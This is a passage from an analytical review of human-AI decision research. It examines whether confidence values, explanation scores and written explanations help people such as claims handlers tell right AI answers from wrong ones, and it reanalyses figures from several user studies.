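The calculation with 1,000 answers assumed that right answers were equally likely to have a high explainability score at both confidence levels, and that the same was true of wrong answers. That assumption fails if the two scores rise and fall together.

In the extreme case, the explainability score is high exactly when the confidence value is high. That leaves only two groups of answers, 600 with high confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with low confidence, of which 50% are right. An analyst who tested the explainability score alone would think it was a good one, because it is high for 540 of the 740 right answers (73%) and only 60 of the 260 wrong ones (23%). The analyst might then treat it as new evidence and multiply the 9 to 1 odds that a high-confidence answer is right by 73 ÷ 23, or about 3.2. The result is roughly 28 to 1, or 97%, which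 would mean about 20 wrong answers among the 600 instead of the actual 60.

This error is most likely when one model produces the answer, the confidence value and the explanation. DecisionRules' *Explainable AI* describes such a feature in software that automates business decisions. When a customer switches it on, the model that produces the result also fills in four fields:

- a "probability" from 0 to 1, for overall confidence in the result;
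- a written reason;
- passages copied from the input;
- warnings about anything the model had to estimate or infer.

Suppose the insurer used this to process the claim with the wrong address. The model reads the plumber's report, finds a slow leak and rejects the claim. It might give a probability of 0.95, a clear reason, an exact quotation and no warnings. The handler sees four apparently reassuring signs, but they all come from one reading of one report. The empty list of warnings adds especially little, because DecisionRules defines the list as empty when the model determined everything with full confidence. Even the "probability" is partly a support score, because the company defines a value close to 1 as meaning that everything in the input was clear and explicit.

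DecisionRules suggests sending a case to a human reviewer when its probability is below a threshold the customer chooses. The reviewer can use the reason and the quoted passages without reading the whole document. This saves time, but the reviewer is relying on the model's choice of evidence. If the model missed an exception for pipes hidden behind a cabinet, the quotations won't include it. The reviewer also won't see wrong answers with a probability above the threshold.

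In a post on the company's blog, Peresta presents the single system as an advantage because customers get explanations by enabling a toggle, "not by building a second system to watch the first". But a second system would often be more useful for catching errors. A simple text search could confirm that each quotation appears in the file. Checking the address against the policy would do more, because it would add evidence that the model hadn't used.

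### One valid explanation, several confidence levels

An explanation can be provably valid and still cover cases in which the model's confidence varies widely. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study *abductive explanations*, which are minimal lists of facts that guarantee a model's decision whatever the other facts are. To find one, the software starts with every fact about a case and tries removing them one at a time. Each time, a logic solver searches for values of the removed facts that would change the decision. If it finds any, the software restores the fact it just removed.

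One of their examples is a toy model with two decision trees that classifies irises. Each tree follows yes-or-no questions about the flower to a number, and the model adds the two numbers together. A negative total means the species is setosa, and the confidence is:

> Confidence in setosa = 1 ÷ (1 + e^total)

For a flower with a petal width of 1.9, the first tree gives −3 or −1, depending on petal length, and the second always gives −2. The total is −5 or −3. Both are negative, so "petal width is 1.9" is a complete and valid explanation for setosa, but the model's confidence is 99.3% when the total is −5 and 95.3% when it is −3.

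That difference is harmless, but with real data it can be much larger. Chagas and colleagues calculate the model's lowest possible confidence in any case that fits the explanation. In one example from census data, the model's confidence in its decision about a person was 98%, and a list of five facts guaranteed that decision. Another person could match all five facts and get the same decision with only 51% confidence. When the researchers required a stronger guarantee, the software found a different list, with six facts, that kept the confidence at 89% or above.

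The gap between confidence and guarantee was typical. For one of the two classes in a set of emails, the model's average confidence was 92%, but the explanations' average guarantee was only 52%. Raising the guarantee to 89% lengthened the average explanation from about 13 facts to 19, out of the 57 available. In 1% to 34% of cases, however, depending on the data and the class, the software found an explanation that was just as short but had a better guarantee.

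Suppose a claims handler learns from a 98% confident rejection that "slow leak, standard policy" guarantees rejection. If the next claim fits the same description and gets the same explanation, the handler could easily assume the model is just as confident, when it may be close to undecided. A validity score wouldn't reveal the difference, since every abductive explanation is valid by construction and would score 100%. The stronger guarantees help with this problem, but they concern the model's confidence, so an insurer would still have to check how often the model is right at that level.

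### Scores computed only on correct answers

FaithLens's explanations were rated only for correct verdicts, and other evaluations also leave out wrong answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, on finding items such as diseases and symptoms in medical texts. When human experts judged whether its explanations of individual items were reasonable, they considered only items it had extracted correctly, and they approved between 88% and 95% of those explanations. On the same six sets of texts, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken items, ranged from 9.9 to 39.8 out of 100.

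Approval was highest and F1 was lowest on the same set, where the model had to find pairs of medical terms and the relationship between them. A designer could truthfully label a system "Explanation quality 95%" even though it got most of that task wrong.

The published 95% approval rate covers only explanations for right answers, so it can't show how often an answer with an approved explanation is right. In the worked example, that rate would mean approved explanations for 703 of the 740 right answers. Nobody has reviewed the explanations for the 260 wrong answers. If reviewers would approve 10% of those, 26 wrong answers would have an approved explanation, and an approved answer would be right 96% of the time. If they would approve 95%, there would be 247, and an approved answer would be right 74% of the time, the same as any other answer.

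Young's study of hints, by contrast, included only wrong answers, so its high faithfulness rates also can't show whether right answers would have scored higher.

Discouragingly, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence in Li and Zhu's study was about 79% to 82% for both correct and incorrect items. On the set with 95% approval, the averages were 79.6% for correct items and 78.9% for incorrect ones. The researchers also noticed that the model explained its mistakes in the same confident tone, though they didn't report how often the experts would have approved those explanations.

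## How people use a confidence value shown with an explanation

When an explanation has no score of its own, the claims handler sees only "Confidence 85%" and the sentence about the slow leak, and has to decide how much weight to give each. Several experiments have measured how people use confidence values, explanations, or both.

### Guessing incomes

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment on what helps people decide when to follow a model's prediction. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. The experiment tested the effects of showing the model's confidence and an explanation made with SHAP, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The confidence value helped people match their trust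 to the model's reliability, but the explanation didn't.

Later papers disagree about whether the confidence value also improved people's decisions. Papantonis and Belle (2023) write in *Why not both?* that it did. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that it didn't, because people couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones at the same confidence level. The second account is easier to believe, because someone can read a low score correctly and still make worse decisions by using their own judgement instead. For example, if a model is right on 60% of its low-confidence predictions and the person is right on only 55% of those cases, they would do better to follow the model.

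That may be why Bansal and colleagues got a better result in 2021. According to Papantonis and Belle, people and the AI were about equally accurate on their own, and showing the prediction with its confidence made the two together more accurate than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further.

Papantonis and Belle looked for other benefits from combining confidence values with explanations. They gave 112 people the income task again, with the threshold raised to $100,000 for inflation, and chose cases on which the model was right 75% of the time. In a pilot, 15 people averaged about 66% without the model. Half of the 56 cases had a model confidence of 80% or more, and the other half had 65% or less. Confidence values alone were again enough to improve performance. Adding explanations gave people a better understanding of the model, both in their own opinion and on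 an objective measure, but this benefit wouldn't help the handler spot a bad rejection.

They also criticised the usual measures of trust, such as how often people agree with a model or switch to its answer after disagreeing. A handler who already believes the leak was slow will agree with the rejection without relying on the AI, and someone who knows nothing about plumbing may follow the AI without trusting it. Agreement rates also don't show whether the AI was right, so the more informative experiments measure agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

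### A certainty score with evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each person judged eight claims from professional fact-checking sites and saw the AI's verdict, its certainty score and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, a third group read a sentence that restated the verdict and certainty score.

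People had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They didn't have to say whether the claim was true. The researchers had tried a true-or-false version on a few volunteers, who tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. The final version therefore pushed people to consider the AI more than they might have on their own.

The table shows how often they used its prediction.

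| | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| AI was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 46.5% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. In all three groups, people used correct predictions 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the explanations didn't noticeably help or hurt their ability to tell the two apart.

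Certainty went with a gap of 16 points, but the score may not have caused all of it. Each claim kept its own score, so people were judging four claims at high certainty and four different ones at low certainty. Evidence that leaves a model certain may well convince a person too. (Because the score was based on entropy, "low certainty" didn't always mean that the AI was probably wrong.)

When asked what they had based each decision on, people named the evidence 68% of the time and the AI's certainty 31% of the time. These answers don't show how much the score influenced them, since it can affect a decision without the person mentioning it.

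People also rated explanations as more useful when certainty was high (5.2 out of 7 on average) than when it was low (4.7). The group with no real explanation showed the same pattern, rating a sentence that merely restated the verdict and score at 5.1 when certainty was high and 4.3 when it was low. These ratings therefore probably reflect the score or the claim more than the quality of the explanation, and a designer shouldn't use them to measure that quality.

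People checked less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Only 55% to 57% of them opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, compared with 83% of people who had no explanation. This doesn't seem to have made them more gullible, since they used wrong predictions about as often as the group without explanations. One reason may be that the explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so people who skipped a document had still seen the relevant part. Some participants said an explanation had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Others found the explanations of certainty contradictory.

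*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints this paper as its seventh chapter, so the two are one experiment.

### Choosing between two confident AIs

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players had to choose between two AIs that often disagreed, whereas the fact-checkers had one AI and one score. The tournament involved 23 players and 16 AI systems, which other participants had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the relevant questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence value and an explanation from each of its two AIs before giving a final answer.

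One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other gave nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team would have lost ten points if it had switched to the answer with the higher confidence, but it kept its own.

Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, compared with 59% for an AI picked at random. The confidence values contributed little to this improvement. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams cited when they revised an answer. The teams cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases and their own knowledge in 35%. Explanations guided 4.4% of the decisions and confidence values 2.2%. Choices based on confidence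 were right 52.3% of the time.

That figure is based on a few dozen decisions at most. They were probably hard ones, because a team had little reason to compare percentages if it knew the answer or both AIs agreed. Still, those are the cases in which a user most needs a confidence value. The two scores also came from different systems, so 93% from one may not have meant the same as 93% from the other. Each AI's score might have been more useful for judging that AI's own answers.

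(Agreement between the AIs had a reported accuracy of 100%, which is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.)

Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and its rating of the reasoning's coherence did so 72% of the time. The best predictors of the team's choice were more superficial. The presence of quotations predicted it 70% of the time, and similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question did so 66% of the time.

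Only one feature, whether the explanation drew on evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors on both lists. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence, while the other proposed a different answer at 80%. A player preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question text, and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was correct. However, confidence values and explanations were not assigned at random in the tournament, so AIs that cited clues may simply have been better AIs.

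### Low confidence and uncertain forecasts in hospitals

Professionals also respond to confidence values, though not always in the intended way. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone. They then completed four rounds of ten images, in which the AI showed progressively more:

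1. a diagnosis;
2. the probability of each of the three diagnoses as well;
3. the suspected location of the tumour as well;
4. which parts of that location it was more or less sure of.

The researchers counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence. Low confidence reduced the clinicians' trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their agreement with the AI by 0.19, and made them take longer over their diagnoses, compared with the round that had no probabilities. High confidence raised trust and agreement slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

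Even in this comparison, practice or tiredness could have contributed to the result, because every clinician completed the rounds in the same order, starting with the one without probabilities. Images on which an AI has low confidence are probably also harder for clinicians.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence made the clinicians less accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance. This result should be checked before anyone relies on it, because the published table may contain a misprint. It lists a statistically significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence and a drop of 8.7 points for low confidence that is far from significant. The larger drop would be so much less certain only if there were very few low-confidence images, but there were enough of them to detect small changes in trust.

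A chart of uncertainty caused more basic problems for the 16 hospital staff in Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who regularly plan shifts. They used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences. In some versions, a shaded band around the forecast line showed the range of likely values, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty.

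The staff were very good at identifying days that needed action, averaging at least 0.94 in every version on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Adding the band also reduced their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. This drop probably reflected confusion about the chart, whereas it would have been a good result if people had understood that a particular forecast was uncertain. One planner asked what to do with the uncertainty.

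In a separate task, the staff accepted or declined six changes to a shift plan, with or without short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted about 4.5 of the six either way, but the reasons affected where they looked. When reasons were shown, the share of viewing time spent on the shift plan, measured with eye-tracking glasses, fell from 73% to 65%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%.

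Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people felt reassured by the reasons and relied on them instead of checking. The fact-checkers also opened less evidence when they had an explanation, and they didn't use the AI more either. The nurses' task had no measure of which suggestions were good, so we can't tell from the eye tracking whether looking less at the plan led to mistakes.

### When explanations persuade

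Palod and colleagues studied people who had nothing to check a model's answers against, unlike the fact-checkers, who could read the evidence, and the nurses, who could consult the plan. They gave 125 high-school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and DeepSeek R1's answers to them. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, without confidence values, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

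| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Researchers worry about persuasive explanations such as the one-sided argument, which made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was larger for right answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against.

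In Palod and colleagues' table, people who read the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who read the two-sided explanation. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell the difference. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

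Their main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it can also mislead. Someone who accepted all eight answers, four of which were wrong, would score 50%. The paper's introduction says that one-sided arguments and full reasoning increased false trust, but the group that saw only the answer had the highest figure, 47.3%, against 41% to 44% for the others. A designer who relied on false trust would choose a one-sided argument over no explanation, even though people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw no explanation.

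Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence changed little after they saw the answer (from 3.7 to 3.6 out of 5) but rose to 3.8 after the explanation.

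### Why the results conflict

The results of these experiments differ most on whether explanations help. Cohen and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the type of task is a possible reason. One used similar visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In both, the AI answered six of the ten questions correctly, and each person saw one kind of help.

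On the puzzles, no kind of help was significantly better than seeing the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the probability of each option found the right answer in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for those who read a language model's explanation, but the differences between groups fell just short of significance. On the LSAT, people who read the language model's explanations did clearly best, getting 72.5% of the questions right, against 48.5% with the answer alone and 47% with probabilities. They were also better at catching the AI's mistakes, although they left more than half of them uncorrected.

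The puzzles and the LSAT differed in more than their use of pictures and words, so the results don't establish that confidence values suit pictures and explanations suit words. The LSAT explanations came from a newer model, and the probabilities differed in quality. On the puzzles they were often spread across several options, whereas on the LSAT the model frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Confidence values that separate right from wrong answers this poorly wouldn't help people on any task. Because nobody saw probabilities and an explanation together, the experiments can't show the effect of combining them.

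The fact-checking task also used words, but there the explanations made no difference to which predictions people used. This may be because the fact-checkers could judge a claim directly from the documents, so an explanation added little. People working on the exam problems had only the explanation, and every kind seemed to help them. On the LSAT, readers could compare each step of the argument with the question, which is harder to do when the explanation is a paragraph describing a picture.

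Access also affects whether people check at all. According to *Show me the evidence*, people in a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Those sources were links to other websites, while the fact-checkers' documents opened on the same screen. Palod and colleagues report that explanations in Kim's experiment made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. So the insurer might get different results from the same explanation depending on whether the plumber's report is one click away or in another system. That would need a direct test, because the two experiments also differed in their questions and instructions.

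Skill accounts for part of the conflict in findings about whether explanations help. Among people who said they knew how to solve an exam problem, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, and none of the explanations improved on that. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figure was 47% with the answer alone and between 51% and 59% with an explanation. The groups who said they could solve the problem were probably small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

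Skill explains less about how people use confidence values. Radiologists became more cautious when the confidence value was low, and the online volunteers in the fact-checking study seemed to do the same. Experienced shift planners misread the uncertainty band because running a ward hadn't taught them to read that kind of chart. In the trivia tournament, teams of middling skill were best at judging when to accept the AI's suggestions, while some strong teams ignored good suggestions and some weak teams accepted bad ones.

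People's confidence in their own answer seems to matter more than their skill. When students' first answer to a puzzle conflicted with the AI's, the least confident students adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident did so 36% of the time. This pattern held after Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether the student and the AI were right. A handler who is certain that the pipe burst may therefore dismiss an 85% confidence value that deserves attention, and one who has no idea may accept it without opening the plumber's report.

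## How people read scores attached to explanations

The claims handler would hardly need a score for the sentence about the slow leak if people could recognise a poor explanation just by reading it. Two older experiments tested whether people can do this by showing them good and bad explanations of the same predictions, without scores.

### Noticing a bad explanation without a score

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to play a social media manager who had to pick out offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15 again after seeing a classifier's decision on each. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw only the decision. Others also saw about four highlighted words per tweet, which were either the words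 that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. The researchers recruited 327 people and got usable answers from 286, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy and explanation type.

The researchers checked whether the two kinds of highlighting differed in faithfulness by cutting each tweet down to its highlighted words and running the classifier again. Its prediction stayed the same at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with random words. Guessing would have matched the original prediction 50% of the time.

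People then rated their trust in the system out of 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Trust depended mainly on accuracy. With the 97% classifier, highlighting random words and highlighting influential words lowered trust by about the same amount. The choice of words mattered only with the 76% classifier, where random words lowered trust significantly and influential ones didn't. That classifier made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, which may have given people a reason to look closely at the highlighted words. They had little reason to do so with the 97% classifier, and no explanation could have made much difference with the 3% classifier.

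People's decisions were more worrying than their self-reports. When the 97% classifier was wrong, people abandoned a correct label to follow it 6% of the time with no explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with the words that had influenced the classifier. The faithful explanations made people more likely to follow a mistake. But each figure comes from only about 30 decisions, because each person had about one chance to make this error. The pattern did not appear with the 76% classifier.

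People were even less sensitive to bad explanations in a larger experiment. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces. Most groups saw a model's guess first, and some also saw a heatmap. One group's heatmaps came from the model itself and mostly marked the eyes and facial lines, another's came from a faulty model that had learned to use background brightness, and a third's were random blobs near the edge of the photo. The predicted ages always came from the same good model, so only the quality of the explanation differed.

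People's guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with the model's prediction alone. When the prediction came with a genuine, faulty or random heatmap, the average errors were 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, respectively. The order is as one would expect, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's, and found no significant differences there either. The margins of error are wide enough that random heatmaps could have moved guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's than no heatmap would, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss of trust.

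People rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were, giving the genuine heatmaps 5.37 out of 7, the faulty ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. A heatmap that ignores the face should score much lower. Some people noticed the problem but used the prediction anyway. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

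Written explanations may be even harder to judge, because they rarely look as strange as a heatmap of the wallpaper. According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image-classification experiment in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. Those people were reacting to plausibility, so the same reaction would not help the handler spot an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

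### Judging answers about unseen pictures

A score could help if people used it to decide which explanations to doubt. He et al. tested this with their two support scores, Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness. Visual Fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that a checking model confirms. Contrastiveness rates how well the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives.

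Participants saw a question about a picture, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. They had to mark the answer as correct or incorrect, or say they were unsure. In one example, the question was whether a surface was barren, crowded, minimalist or empty. The model answered "empty" and explained that a black cat in front of a computer screen was the only object there. Below this, the display showed 50% for "AI Confidence that the explanation accurately describes the image details" and 37% for confidence that it "rules out the other choices". These low scores were a useful warning, because the correct answer was "crowded".

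All the answers in the main test came from LLaVA, a small open model. The researchers picked 100 questions from each of two datasets, A-OKVQA (everyday pictures) and VizWiz (photos taken by blind and low-vision people), and the model had answered half of each set correctly. Each version of the display had 30 participants per dataset, who each judged ten answers, for a total of 300 judgements. Participants earned 10 cents for a correct judgement, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "unsure". They had to wait long enough to read the explanation before answering. All were native English speakers in the United States with at least a first degree. The study didn't specifically recruit blind or low-vision people, who would benefit most from such scores.

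These are the results for A-OKVQA:

| Shown with the explanation | Unsure | Accuracy when not unsure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 8.7% | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random score | 14.3% | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 7.3% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 9.0% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 10.7% | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
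| Average of the two | 7.3% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 10.0% |
| Product of the two | 9.3% | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product did best. Compared with an explanation alone, it raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3 points.

With 300 judgements per display, the 11.1-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made ten of the judgements and people differ in how trusting they are.

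He and colleagues left out "unsure" replies when they calculated accuracy, but their table shows that the two error rates are shares of all the wrong or right answers, including those that people were unsure about. Over-reliance therefore falls when a person moves from accepting a wrong answer to being unsure about it, even though they haven't identified the mistake. If "unsure" counts as a failure to judge correctly, accuracy was 54.0% without a score and 63.7% with the product, a gain of 9.7 points, which is still substantial.

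For VizWiz, the researchers tested Visual Fidelity but not Contrastiveness. Visual Fidelity raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7% and cut over-reliance from 55.3% to 44.7%, while under-reliance stayed at about 20%.

### What a random number did

For one group, the software picked a random number between 0 and 100% for each answer and displayed it as "AI Confidence that the explanation is correct". This control separates the effect of the information in a score from the effect of seeing any number.

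The random score cut over-reliance by 10 points, about two-thirds as much as the product did and more than either Visual Fidelity or Contrastiveness did when shown alone. A company that tested only for over-reliance might therefore mistake a random score for a good explainability score.

But the random score made people warier of every answer, including the right ones. The published rates imply these shares of answers accepted:

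| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 78.7% | 60.7% | 18.0 points |
| Random score | 69.3% | 50.7% | 18.7 points |
| Product of the two | 81.3% | 45.3% | 36.0 points |

People who saw random scores were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no scores. The product score doubled the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Compared with the random score, it mainly helped people accept more right answers (81.3% against 69.3%), and it reduced over-reliance by only about 5 points more. The study didn't test random scores on VizWiz, so some of the drop in over-reliance there may also have come from a general loss of trust.

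How much the product would help in ordinary use also depends on how often the model is right. LLaVA was right on about 70% of the full set of 500 A-OKVQA questions, compared with half of those used in the experiment. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw the product would judge about 71% of answers correctly and be unsure about 10%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be correct 70% of the time. The product would still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, or if "unsure" leads to a useful second check.

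### The same number under another name

He and colleagues then kept the numbers the same and changed the labels. If people pay attention to what a score measures, they should use a number differently when it describes the details in a picture than when it describes the strength of an argument.

| Score shown | Label: "AI Confidence that the explanation…" | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
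|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | is correct | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Product | accurately describes the image details | 67.5% | 44.4% | 16.0% |
| Product | rules out the other choices | 68.5% | 44.7% | 13.3% |
| Visual Fidelity | accurately describes the image details | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | is correct | 61.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| Contrastiveness | rules out the other choices | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
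| Contrastiveness | is correct | 69.1% | 50.0% | 6.7% |

The label made little difference to accuracy or over-reliance in most cases, and the researchers conclude that people respond to the numbers rather than to the label. If that is true in general, the claims handler could be misled, because "Faithfulness 95%" and "Confidence 95%" would have much the same effect on the decision, although only the confidence value is meant to indicate whether the rejection is right.

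The test was too weak to establish that. Every label began with "AI Confidence that the explanation", so someone skimming would have read the same opening words each time. No label included a statement that the number wasn't the chance of a correct answer, or a plain description such as "details confirmed in the picture".

The samples were also too small to show that labels don't matter. With the contrastiveness score, accuracy was 5 points higher under the general label and over-reliance was almost 7 points lower. When the product appeared under the label about image details, people rejected nearly twice as many right answers. Different people saw each label, so either difference could be due to chance, as could the close agreement elsewhere in the table. An experiment would need about 1,400 judgements per label, rather than 300, to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference in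 accuracy.

A more charitable explanation is that people couldn't see the picture, so any score was useful to them only as a clue about the answer. Someone who understood that 37% referred to ruling out the other choices would have good reason to doubt the answer, as would someone who took it for a 37% chance of being right. Their decisions would look the same. To tell these two readings apart, researchers could ask people what the number meant, or show them a score that clearly has no bearing on correctness. The random score had no bearing on correctness either, but the screen presented it as the AI's confidence, so people who followed it weren't misreading the label.

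Interviews suggest that many people don't attach a fixed meaning even to "confidence". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users designs with labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the response was correct, and others the proportion of it that was accurate or came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so they didn't need to. Several switched meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but a person who takes confidence to mean agreement with a source is reading a confidence value as a support score. The handler could therefore misread the 85% as well as the 95%.

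### Does better calibration help users?

He and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when a score is better calibrated. They showed four scores with different calibration errors under the same general label. Expected calibration error (ECE) explained about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy, and the researchers conclude that calibration is an important factor in how useful a score is.

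Their other results suggest a different cause. This table adds each score's discrimination on the full set of 500 questions:

| Score | ECE | Discrimination (right minus wrong) | People's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.270 | 0.181 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Average of the two | 0.227 | 0.212 | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 0.243 | 69.1% | 50.0% |
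| Product of the two | 0.133 | 0.320 | 70.2% | 45.3% |

People made better decisions with each increase in the scores' discrimination. Their decisions did not quite follow the order of calibration, since Contrastiveness had a slightly higher calibration error than the average but led to better decisions. Discrimination plausibly matters more here because people had to sort answers into right and wrong. With only four scores, though, either relationship could easily be a coincidence.

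### Adding the explanation and score in stages

In a supplementary study, the same people judged each answer three times. They saw the answer alone, then with its explanation, then with a score as well. The table shows the results for A-OKVQA. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the people who weren't unsure.

| Score added at the end | Unsure with answer only | Unsure with explanation | Unsure with score |
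|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 65.3% (67.3%) | 19.0% (63.4%) | 5.0% (63.5%) |
| Contrastiveness | 65.7% (58.3%) | 17.7% (60.7%) | 6.3% (61.2%) |
| Both scores | 77.3% (58.8%) | 38.0% (54.8%) | 9.7% (64.2%) |
| Average of the two | 86.0% (54.8%) | 35.3% (63.9%) | 6.0% (63.5%) |

Reading an explanation made people far more willing to give a verdict, but not consistently more accurate. Adding a score made them even more willing. He et al. write that accuracy rose steadily as people received more information, but the table shows this only for Contrastiveness, where the rise was small. Adding a score helped most clearly when people saw both scores, which raised accuracy from 54.8% to 64.2%.

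Only the final judgement could earn a bonus, so people gained nothing by committing themselves earlier. This may also explain why "unsure" replies fell at the last stage. The study had no group that reached that stage without a score, so it can't show how many people would have made up their minds anyway.

### Two scores for a skin lesion

None of these displays included a separate confidence value for the answer. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues came closer to the handler's screen because it showed 418 adults in the UK a melanoma score and a reliability score together, along with a heatmap and a human expert's outline of the lesion. However, the reliability score rates how familiar the photograph is to the model, not the quality of the heatmap, so it isn't an explainability score.

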